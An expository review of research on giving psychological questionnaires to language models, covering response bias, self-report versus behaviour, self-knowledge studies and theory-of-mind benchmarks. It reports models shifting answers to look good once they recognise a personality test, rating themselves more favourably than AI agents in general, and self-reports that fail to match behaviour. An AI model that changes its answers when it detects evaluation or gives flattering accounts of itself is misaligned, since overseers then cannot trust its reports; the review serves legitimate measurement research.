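In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used these formulas to compare 56 models with 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open-source, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. Every model answered a 300-item Big Five inventory, with each item in a new conversation.

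Meyer and colleagues averaged each respondent's answers to forward and reverse items separately. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with items about worrying should agree less with items about being calm, so the two averages should correlate negatively. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with its opposite.

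If trait and bias are independent, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two averages. For neuroticism it was 0.68 in models, which gives 84%, and −0.82 in people, which gives 9%. Across the Big Five, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed between 0.55 and 0.74 without them.

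Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so acquiescence alone doesn't explain the bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models favour "yes" and others "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested 37,975 variations of survey-style questions and found that models leaned towards "no" in English. Researchers therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting the amount of agreement they would expect from people.

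Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Researchers usually use internal consistency to judge whether a scale's items belong together, but a respondent who always leans towards the same response will seem consistent if all the items are scored in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues tested this by adding 24 instruments for measuring attitudes to risk, some of which used choices between gambles. For these choices, the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a question where the risky option is labelled A instead of B.

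Across all 29 instruments, the average correlation between items fell almost in step with the share of reverse-keyed items (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). Where nearly all items pointed the same way, the average correlation between them was 0.61. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

for $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$. Ten such items would have an alpha of 0.94, well above the 0.7 that researchers usually consider adequate. On balanced instruments the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative.

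More capable models did somewhat better. On Meyer and colleagues' overall index of bias, the average person scored 0.09, proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open models averaged 0.48. These figures are rough because there were only ten proprietary models. The 81–90% is a share of the differences between models, not of any particular model's answer. It would therefore be high if the models had very similar traits, even if none of them was badly biased.

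### Trying to look good

Balanced items don't detect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Someone who wants to seem calm will answer 1 and 5 to the pair above, as a calm person would. In Meyer and colleagues' analysis, this bias would count as part of the trait.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found a bias toward socially desirable answers by changing how many questions a model was given at once. When the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its scores on the other four Big Five traits rose. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 88th percentile.

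The likely explanation is that the models recognised the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five randomly chosen questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one shifted its answers even when it saw only a single question. Reversing all the items roughly halved the effect but did not remove it, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, can't be the whole cause.

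Those models are now old, but newer ones can shift their answers in the same way. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 invented characters to play, each with a known Big Five profile. The models were told to answer once honestly, in character, and once to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved every model's scores in the desirable direction on all five traits.

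Okada and colleagues then paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, and asked the model which one described the character better. Neither choice was obviously more flattering, and only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. The new format recovered the characters' profiles somewhat less well, perhaps partly because it collected 30 answers instead of 60.

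The experiment shows that researchers can redesign a questionnaire to resist a particular bias. It doesn't show that the models have personalities of their own, because the prompts already contained the profiles that the questionnaire recovered.

### What the scores have in common

If questionnaires measured separate traits in models, a model's empathy score should predict little about its score for a trait such as need for certainty. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and looked for the single dimension that captured the most variation between models. It captured 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores, and the next dimension captured 12.0%. Scores on a standard empathy questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, had an absolute correlation of 0.946 with the main dimension,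 so the two shared about 89% of their variation.

Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the dimension partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human would, the models disagreed less on many items. A score based on those items correlated 0.864 with the main dimension. Three psychology interns who didn't know the hypothesis also rated 300 items on six properties. Items about inner life tended to lie towards one end of the dimension and socially desirable items towards the other, but the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items.

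A language model might disagree with a questionnaire statement such as "I feel sad when a friend is upset" because it doesn't claim to have feelings or friends, and it would then get a low empathy score. A developer could raise the score by training the model to claim feelings, without improving its replies to grieving users.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 47.1% figure. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the items in each questionnaire by the main pattern in the models' answers, instead of using the normal scoring keys. This probably makes a common tendency easier to find. They also had no human comparison group, so we don't know how large a common dimension people would show on the same tests.

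Some models don't answer many of the questions in human questionnaires. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models 777 questions from 21 questionnaires and got usable answers to 70.12% of the questions on average. Claude 3.5 gave usable answers to only about half. A model might instead reply that an AI assistant can't attend parties. Telling the models to act as participants in a psychological assessment and answer from their authentic feelings raised the average to 90.40%.

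Xie and colleagues found that this role-playing prompt changed scores only slightly, by an average of 3.3% where they rose and 2.1% where they fell. But they could compare only the questions that a model answered both with and without the prompt. This excludes the questions it answered only when playing a role, where the role probably mattered most.

They also gave the questionnaires in eight languages. On 43 of 112 subscales, scores in another language differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2%. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love. The models may really behave differently in Arabic, or the translated items may have different intercepts. Two researchers checked a sample of the machine translations, but even a correct translation can work differently as a test item, which is why the makers of the Chinese empathy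 scale tested for invariance.

### Should models take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop new tests for them instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. An item's loading, meaning how strongly it reflects a trait, may differ between humans and models. The traits themselves may also be the wrong ones to measure, since the Big Five came from observing how people differ, and models may differ in other ways.

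They also object that in many studies of models' personalities, almost any result would count as a success. If a model's average scores resemble people's, researchers can say that it has a human-like personality, and if they don't, that it has a different one. Neither result shows whether the questionnaire measures personality in the model.

The comparison with the robot assumes part of what is in dispute. We know that a robot arm has no pulse, but Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. Researchers can test whether the human factor model explains the models' answers. So far it has mostly explained them badly, which is a good reason not to take existing profiles at face value but doesn't rule out that a revised questionnaire could work.

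Psychologists already revise questionnaires for new populations and validate them again. Sühr and colleagues allow for this, since they object to interpreting the scores as human traits unless researchers have validated both the construct and the measurement model for language models. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to start with items written for humans or build a questionnaire from observed model behaviour.

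To validate a questionnaire again for language models, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a respondent. A model could count as one individual, or as many if it plays different characters. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but that many derive from a few originals. Fifty closely related models provide much less information than 50 unrelated ones. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that even 56 models is a small sample for studying individual differences.

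For a human questionnaire to keep its meaning for a language model, its items would have to apply to the model without a prompt telling it to act as a person. The items should stay internally consistent when half of them are reverse-keyed, and the scores shouldn't jump when the questionnaire is recognisable as a test. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the response scale on half the items might separate trait from bias without rewriting the items, but nobody has tested this yet.

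How much invariance the questionnaire needs depends on the claim. To say that models are more agreeable than people, researchers need scalar invariance between models and people. Someone who only wants to choose between chatbots doesn't need the human comparison, but does need the questionnaire to work the same way for each chatbot. Demanding exact invariance would be unfair, because human questionnaires rarely achieve it. Van De Schoot and colleagues describe methods that tolerate many small differences in loadings and intercepts. Those methods wouldn't help if the questionnaire's items fail to group into the intended traits.

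Stable rankings of models are useful evidence, but they aren't enough to validate a questionnaire. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the cultural values of 20 models with scenarios in which both options were legitimate. Changes of role, topic, language or sampling settings could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, yet the models stayed in broadly the same order. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's response bias was fairly consistent within the same type of test, so bias can also produce a stable order. Validation therefore also has to show that the scores predict something outside the questionnaire, such as how a model treats an upset user.

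## Whether a model's answers predict its behaviour

A chatbot might rate itself 5 out of 5 on "I stay patient with people who are upset". The rating is useful to a developer only if the chatbot does stay patient when an upset person writes to it. Checking this tests the rating's criterion validity, with the chatbot's behaviour as the criterion.

Some researchers ask whether models that describe themselves as more patient than others also behave more patiently. A company choosing a chatbot needs to know this. Other researchers run one model many times under slightly different settings and ask whether its behaviour changes along with its self-description. A questionnaire could predict behaviour well in one comparison and badly in the other, because differences between models may not have the same causes as differences between runs of one model.

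### Coherent profiles, unpredictable behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first compared two versions of each of six language models, one trained only to predict text and the other trained further to follow instructions. The further training reduced variation in answers to personality questionnaires by 40% for the Big Five traits and by 45% for self-regulation, which is control over one's own behaviour. It also made the traits correlate much as they do in people. For example, higher conscientiousness scores went with higher self-regulation scores.

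They then gave 12 instruction-trained models tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them.
- Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it switches.
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, once at first and once on review.
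- Implicit bias: the model pairs words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction known from human studies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Chance alone would make about 5% of links significant at the usual threshold, so some of the traits probably were related to behaviour. But a developer can't use an agreeableness score to predict sycophancy without knowing whether a higher score means more sycophancy or less.

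Han and colleagues also told the models to play an agreeable character. The models' agreeableness scores on a questionnaire rose sharply, but their sycophancy changed little, and the changes were inconsistent across three wordings of the instruction. A developer who checked only the questionnaire would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

Perhaps the tasks were too different from the questions, since a personality questionnaire has little in common with a card game. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) chose tests and tasks whose subjects were more closely related. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. To measure behaviour, they had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to American cities, and advise people facing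 moral dilemmas.

Test scores correlated with each other roughly as theory predicts: 0.47 between sexism and racism, and 0.43 between respect for authority and benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. But their correlations with behaviour were weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and community, a pattern that can count against women in hiring.

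Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women or Black people can trigger safeguards that a request for a letter does not. Such safeguards might also explain why the tests agreed, since a model trained to reject offensive statements would get low scores for both sexism and racism. The evidence is limited because each construct had only one kind of task and the sample was small. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and even the agreement between the tests falls just short of that.

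Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people did, but many changed their answers when the response options were reversed. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. A score that depends on the order of the options can't predict much, so the answer format may explain part of the failure to predict behaviour.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

Psychologists wouldn't expect a broad trait to predict a particular action well. In people, correlations between personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the Big Five with questionnaires based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. According to this theory, people's actions depend most directly on their intentions, which depend in turn on their attitude to the action, the social pressure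 they feel and how much control they think they have. In people, intentions correlate about 0.47 with behaviour.

Items in the new questionnaire specify a behaviour and its setting, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, whereas a Big Five item might cover whether the respondent is generally cautious. Kocielnik and colleagues gave both kinds of item to 11 models, along with the same four types of task that Han's team had used. They ran each model under 27 combinations of temperature (which controls randomness), random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). For each combination, they used two versions of the questionnaire that described opposite policies, such as relying on independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. This gave about 54 observations per model and task.

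When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, intentions and attitudes predicted behaviour fairly well. Their mean correlation with behaviour was 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the three tasks that are under deliberate control according to the theory. On the same tasks, the most predictive Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07. Three of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction, which is no better than chance.

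So part of the earlier failure came from using the wrong questionnaire. But models varied widely around the average of 0.40. Pooled across all four tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose answers tended to predict the opposite of its behaviour.

Kocielnik and colleagues describe the 0.40 as matching the human level, which is generous. The human figure comes from comparing people with each other, and people usually act some time after they answer the questionnaire, whereas the models still had their answers in context when they acted.

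### Priming and disposition

A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so a questionnaire about deferring to others can influence whether the model defers later in the same conversation. Psychologists call this priming. A disposition, by contrast, is a lasting tendency that should shape both the answers and the behaviour even when they occur in separate conversations.

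Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire in one conversation and the task in another. The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour in each arrangement, using the questionnaire scale that best predicted each task. The last two columns show how well self-reports matched between the two arrangements, and how well behaviour did.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
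|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the relation disappeared. The models still described themselves in much the same way, with a consistency of 0.59, so unstable answers can't be the main reason, but their behaviour had changed. A model tended to keep its position after answering questions about independent judgement and to give way after answering questions about deferring. Without the questionnaire, nothing pushed it in either direction. For Qwen3-235B, the consistency of behaviour was −0.96, so the settings in which it gave way most often after the questionnaire were those in which it gave way least often without it.

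The correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its sycophancy is a respectable 0.47 when both are tested in the same conversation. That result may not carry over to ordinary use, because users don't begin by asking a chatbot whether it intends to defer to them.

For implicit bias, the relation between answers and behaviour held because the behaviour hardly depended on the conversation (its consistency was 0.98). This suggests that the word associations came from training. But stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped associations, so taking the intentions at face value would lead to the wrong prediction.

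Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the inverse relation as a sign of compensatory effort, which is sometimes seen in people trying hard to suppress a bias. They count it as agreeing with the theory, which raises the pooled figures for some models. In people, however, stated attitudes and implicit associations usually have a weak positive correlation of about 0.15 to 0.25. A correlation of −0.66 may reflect training that changes what a model says about bias more than it changes the model's associations, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

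Honesty is the most encouraging case, because much of the relation between answers and behaviour remained, in the expected direction, when the two were measured in separate conversations. A disposition could explain this, but so could the system prompt that the two conversations shared. When results were pooled across tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

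To test whether a stable identity across conversations would restore the correlation between self-reports and behaviour, Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 detailed characters to play. The characters generally made self-reports more consistent, but no model that had lost the correlation regained it. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

### A questionnaire written for language models

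All these questionnaires came from human psychology, and the previous section showed that such tests can lack measurement invariance between people and models. A questionnaire about things that models do might predict their behaviour better. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this idea in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. One asks whether the model gives more background than the user requested. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 agree-or-disagree statements produced five traits:

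- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with them.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: being original and giving opinions.
- Verbosity: adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

The questionnaire did very well on internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every trait, and the same five traits appeared when Contreras analysed the two halves of the data separately.

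To measure behaviour, each model was given 20 everyday requests five times each, which produced 2,500 replies in total. On the five traits, 151 people rated 300 of these replies. The average correlation between a model's self-report and its human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below the average model on guardedness in its self-report, but slightly above average in the human ratings.

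A questionnaire can have a high Cronbach's alpha even when a model's answers don't predict its behaviour. If a model has learned in training to describe itself as careful, it will agree every time with many differently worded statements about being careful, however it behaves.

Even different forms of self-report gave conflicting results. Sixty of the items described a situation and asked the model to choose its most likely response. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the statements, with an average correlation of −0.07.

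### When the criterion is noisy

The human ratings were themselves imperfect, and a noisy criterion can hide a real relation. Suppose a model's average rating $Y$ is its true level of the trait, $T$, plus random error from the particular raters and replies. The reliability of the ratings, $r_{yy}$, is the share of the variation in $Y$ that comes from $T$. Random error makes the ratings vary more without bringing them any closer to the self-reports, so the observed correlation shrinks:

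$$r_{XY} = r_{XT}\sqrt{r_{yy}}$$

With a reliability of 0.50, even a perfect self-report would correlate only 0.71 with the ratings. The self-reports contain some error too, so the full correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides by the square root of both reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Self-reported verbosity had an observed correlation of 0.40 with human ratings. The self-report had a reliability of 0.994, measured by comparing two halves of the runs, and the human ratings had a reliability of 0.31. The highest correlation we could expect to observe was therefore √(0.994 × 0.31) ≈ 0.56. Dividing 0.40 by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of about 0.71, so self-reported verbosity may be quite closely related to actual verbosity.

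| Trait | Observed correlation | Reliability of ratings | Highest expected correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

For the other four traits, the correlations remain small or negative after the correction, because it only multiplies each one by a fixed amount. Guardedness is the clearest failure because its ratings were the most reliable. If the true correlation were 0.50, the observed correlation should have been about 0.39, but the upper end of the observed correlation's confidence interval is 0.16.

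The evidence is weaker for responsiveness and boldness. Their confidence intervals extend to 0.46 and 0.47, or nearly 0.70 after correction, so a substantial relation remains possible. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even this apparent success could be due to chance. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

More ratings per model would reduce the noise in the criterion but would not make up for the missing models. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises with additional measurements, raising the reliability of the verbosity ratings from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or roughly 330 per model instead of 37.

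Self-reports can also be checked against measures that don't involve raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies, but 0.35 with how often the model offered to do more. Models that describe themselves as verbose may therefore make more of these offers without writing longer replies.

The choice of requests could also matter. On the four requests designed to bring out caution, the correlation for guardedness was 0.35 instead of −0.14. That figure is based on only a few ratings per model and isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing five traits, but it is a reason to collect more replies to requests where caution matters.

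### The same problem in people

Psychologists often find that questionnaires and laboratory tasks give different results. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which people's self-reported self-control correlated only 0.10 with tasks that require mental control. The weak correlation may be largely due to the tasks. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* describes research with about 1,500 people in which risk-taking tasks were less reliable than questionnaires and less closely related to how often people took risks in real life.

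A laboratory task captures a few minutes of behaviour, while a questionnaire asks people to summarise months or years. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* adds that experimenters often design tasks to produce the same strong effect in nearly everyone. Such tasks help show that the effect exists, but they leave few stable differences between people for a questionnaire to predict.

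The card game in Han's study could have the same weakness. So if a model's self-report doesn't predict how many cards it turns over, that is weak evidence that the self-report is useless. The later studies provide stronger evidence because they use reference letters and everyday requests, which resemble what users ask models to do.

But the human findings don't justify trusting a model's self-report over its behaviour on a task. People's questionnaire answers have independent support because they relate to the risks people take outside the laboratory, but a model's answers need separate evidence. People have also had years to observe themselves, while language models may have no comparable record of their own conduct.

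*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) makes it less plausible that questionnaires fail to predict models' behaviour because that behaviour is too erratic. It built behavioural profiles from concrete scenarios and found that two halves of the scenarios gave very similar profiles, with a mean correlation of 0.93. The questionnaire scores still differed from those profiles by an average of 22.7 percentage points. This gap could be harmless if every model overstated a trait equally, because the questionnaire would still rank the models correctly.

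*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into scenarios, so that the questions and the behaviour matched as closely as possible. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports still often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in those scenarios.

### Self-knowledge or general knowledge?

A model may predict its own behaviour correctly without drawing on knowledge of itself. If it was trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, it could predict how a typical assistant behaves, and the prediction would often be right for that model too because assistants have much in common.

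Blandfort and Pawar (2026) separated these possibilities in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured 12 model versions on nine evaluations covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, discrimination and sycophancy. Within each evaluation, they also asked the model to predict how often it would behave that way in different situations. In one evaluation, for example, the model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of a range of exam subjects. They then correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

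| What the researchers asked | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking about that particular model didn't, since other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own did. The models also described themselves flatteringly. Where a high rate was harmful, they gave themselves rates about 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. Larger and newer models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, though the study couldn't rule out a small one.

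On two evaluations of whether models follow policies during longer tasks, most of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model, so self-reports could have shown self-knowledge. But self-reports from a description correlated only 0.01 and 0.08 with behaviour on these evaluations.

A model's general knowledge of how assistants behave can help predict which situations will cause trouble. It is much less useful for choosing between chatbots, because that choice depends on how they differ. A researcher who finds that a model's self-reports correlate with its behaviour should therefore check whether its answers to the same questions about assistants in general predict that behaviour equally well.

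### Causes inside the model

A questionnaire and a task are worded differently, so they might put a model in different internal states even if a single disposition could influence both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four small open models using a technique called steering. They added a fixed pattern to a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, and used the same pattern during both the questionnaire and the task.

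Patterns made from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but didn't clearly change behaviour in any of 40. Patterns made from the models' own choices in a task changed behaviour in all 16 tests but barely affected the answers. Patterns made from direct instructions to take risks affected both, but only about a third of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger numbers.

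Borsboom's account of validity requires this kind of evidence, because it holds that the trait must cause the score. The patterns that changed these models' answers were mostly separate from the patterns that changed the risks they took. By combining two patterns, the researchers could make a model describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

The experiment covered one trait in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may differ. It also casts doubt on whether these models have a general tendency to take risks, because the patterns taken from a model's choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect in another, where the model decided how far to pump up a balloon that could burst. If risk-taking in a card game and with a balloon have separate causes, no single score can predict both well, and a developer who cares about risky financial advice would have to test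 the model on financial advice.

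## What fixed questions leave out of theory of mind and moral judgement

Most benchmarks use fixed items, which give every model the same text and score its one answer, so models are easy to compare. But theory of mind and moral judgement partly consist of working out which facts matter and adjusting to another person, and the writer of a fixed item has often done much of this before the model sees it.

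### Turning a situation into an item

A designer might turn the case of the brothers who haven't spoken since the funeral into this moral question: "Sam lied to his brother about their mother's will, and they haven't spoken since. Saturday is his brother's birthday. Should Sam (A) phone to apologise or (B) leave him alone?"

To write this question, the designer first selects the facts. Sam also has a new job, a broken boiler and a cousin who says the brother is still angry, and in real life Sam has to work out that only the cousin matters here. By using the word "lied", the designer also decides for the reader how to describe what Sam did, which Sam may think of as keeping quiet until after the funeral.

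The designer then leaves out how the brother would react to Sam. A real brother might answer a text message warmly or ignore it, and Sam would learn something either way. Finally, the designer allows the model only one reply, A or B, whereas a friend could ask Sam what his brother said at the funeral or suggest sending a card first.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes similar editing in published moral test items. Writers keep the details whose moral importance is obvious and leave out eye-catching but irrelevant ones, such as the weather. They use loaded verbs like "steal" or "save" and often end with a forced choice. Readers expect a writer to mention only what is relevant, so they can assume that every remaining detail matters.

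Every test leaves things out, which is a problem when a benchmark claims to measure an ability that the question's writer has already used on the model's behalf. Leaving out irrelevant details, such as the weather in GSM8K's problem about selling clips, does no harm.

### A false belief and a transparent bag

Psychologists introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out when children understand what other people believe. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave, then watches someone else move it. A child who understands that the first person missed the move will expect them to look in the original place.

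Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review theory-of-mind tests of language models. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman (2023) changed the task by making the bag transparent.

| | Original item | Altered item |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Label | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| What the character can see | The label | The label and the popcorn |
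| What the character believes is inside | Chocolate | Popcorn |

To answer the original item by reasoning, a model has to separate what it knows from what the character knows. But it could also answer correctly if it had learned that stories like this one end with the character believing the label. The altered item distinguishes these explanations because the learned pattern now gives the wrong answer. Ullman found many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original and failed the altered version.

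The altered item serves the same purpose as a reverse-keyed question in a personality questionnaire. A model that always answers with the label would score 100% on a test of only original items and 50% on an equal mix of original and altered items. It would score 0% if each point required getting both versions of an item right.

The early results depended heavily on where the items came from. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks collected from earlier studies, which its training data probably included. On a newly written set of theory-of-mind tasks, it scored about 10 percentage points lower than people. On 40 new false-belief tasks, it did about as well as six-year-olds. These scores are now out of date, but they show how much well-known items can inflate a model's score.

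Pi and colleagues (2025) object that many failures on Ullman's items come from missing physical knowledge. A model trained only on text has never looked through a transparent bag, so it may not infer that the character can see the popcorn. When the researchers stated such implications explicitly, many of the errors disappeared.

Whether the models' errors count as failures of theory of mind depends on how the construct is defined. If it means working out beliefs from what a person has perceived, the models had the ability but lacked a fact about bags. If it also includes noticing what someone can perceive, the extra sentence gave them part of the answer. People outside a test rarely say what they can see, so a benchmark meant to predict everyday performance needs some items that state what a person can see and others that leave it to be inferred, and should report the two separately.

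### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

The character with the bag never responds to the model's answer. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks therefore measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone else will do. They contrast it with functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that person. Psychologists usually take for granted that people who expect a particular move will act on that expectation, and Riemer and colleagues tested whether language models do.

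For literal theory of mind, they compare a partner's actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ over $T$ rounds with the predicted actions $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T$:

$$L_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures distance, and $\phi$ can translate the actions into something more abstract, such as goals or beliefs. In the experiments, the loss is the percentage of moves that the model predicted wrongly.

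For functional theory of mind, they use regret, the difference between the rewards $r_t^*$ that the best possible response to this partner would have earned and the rewards $r_t$ that the model did earn:

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^*-r_t)$$

If a win at rock-paper-scissors earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, always playing paper against a player who always plays rock would earn 100 points over 100 rounds. Choosing the three moves equally often would earn about 0 points, since wins and losses would roughly cancel out, so the regret (the shortfall from the best strategy) would be about 1 point per round. Several open models chose the three moves almost equally often, even though they had learned to predict that their opponent would play rock.

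The table shows results against partners that always repeat one move. The counting program predicts the partner's next move from how often each move has occurred, and it learns by trial and error which replies win.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
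| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

The middle column is calculated from the model's prediction errors. Suppose the partner plays rock. If the model expects scissors, it plays rock and ties, scoring 1 point less than if it had won. If it expects paper, it plays scissors and loses, scoring 2 points less. A wrong prediction therefore lowers the score by 1.5 points on average, so Llama 2's error rate of 3.2% should have produced a regret of 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 points per round. Its actual regret was about 20 times as high.

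By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a model trained to reason at length before answering, predicted poorly but played slightly better than the counting program. It was less consistent against partners using strategies similar to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, its regret against such a partner was 4.789 per round, compared with 0.248 for the counting program. In Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, it beat the counting program by 0.045 to 0.468.

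The table shows that a model can be good at predicting a partner but poor at adapting to one, or the reverse. It doesn't show how well current systems play, because its open models date from 2023 to 2025.

No opponent can exploit a player who mixes moves evenly, so a game theorist might defend the models that did this. Riemer and colleagues reply that the strategy is sensible against the worst possible opponent but wasteful against someone who has played rock 99 times. Assistants mostly work with people who aren't trying to beat them.

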